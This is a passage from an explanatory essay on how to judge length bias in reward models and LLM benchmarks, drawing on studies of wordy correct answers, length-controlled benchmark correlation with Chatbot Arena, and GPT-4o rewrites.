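A narrower standard can avoid much of the difficulty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, whose answers are right or wrong. They had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of about 170 words to about 480, then checked how often each reward model preferred each version to an incorrect solution. An older reward model preferred the short version no more often than chance, but usually preferred the long one. Several leading models did the opposite, and were more likely to prefer the incorrect solution when the correct one was wordy. Developers had trained these models on data selected to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

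Fein and colleagues require only that wordiness not cause a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. They don't require that length have no effect on scores in general. Their standard is clear because correctness in arithmetic doesn't depend on how much explanation a reader needs, but the standard doesn't determine how long the answer about bleach should be.

Other checks use human opinion as the standard. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that controlling for length raised one automatic benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That is good evidence that the correction helps the benchmark predict people's votes. But votes are ratings too, and the benchmark's agreement with them can't show whether the voters also favour longer answers.

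Reber and colleagues also apply their method to helpfulness, by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to be more or less helpful. They note that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" are different instructions, and that changing the instruction changes the attribute under study. Given the second instruction, GPT-4o would probably add the warning about bleach, which would make the answer longer. An experimenter who also held length fixed would be asking GPT-4o to add information without adding text.
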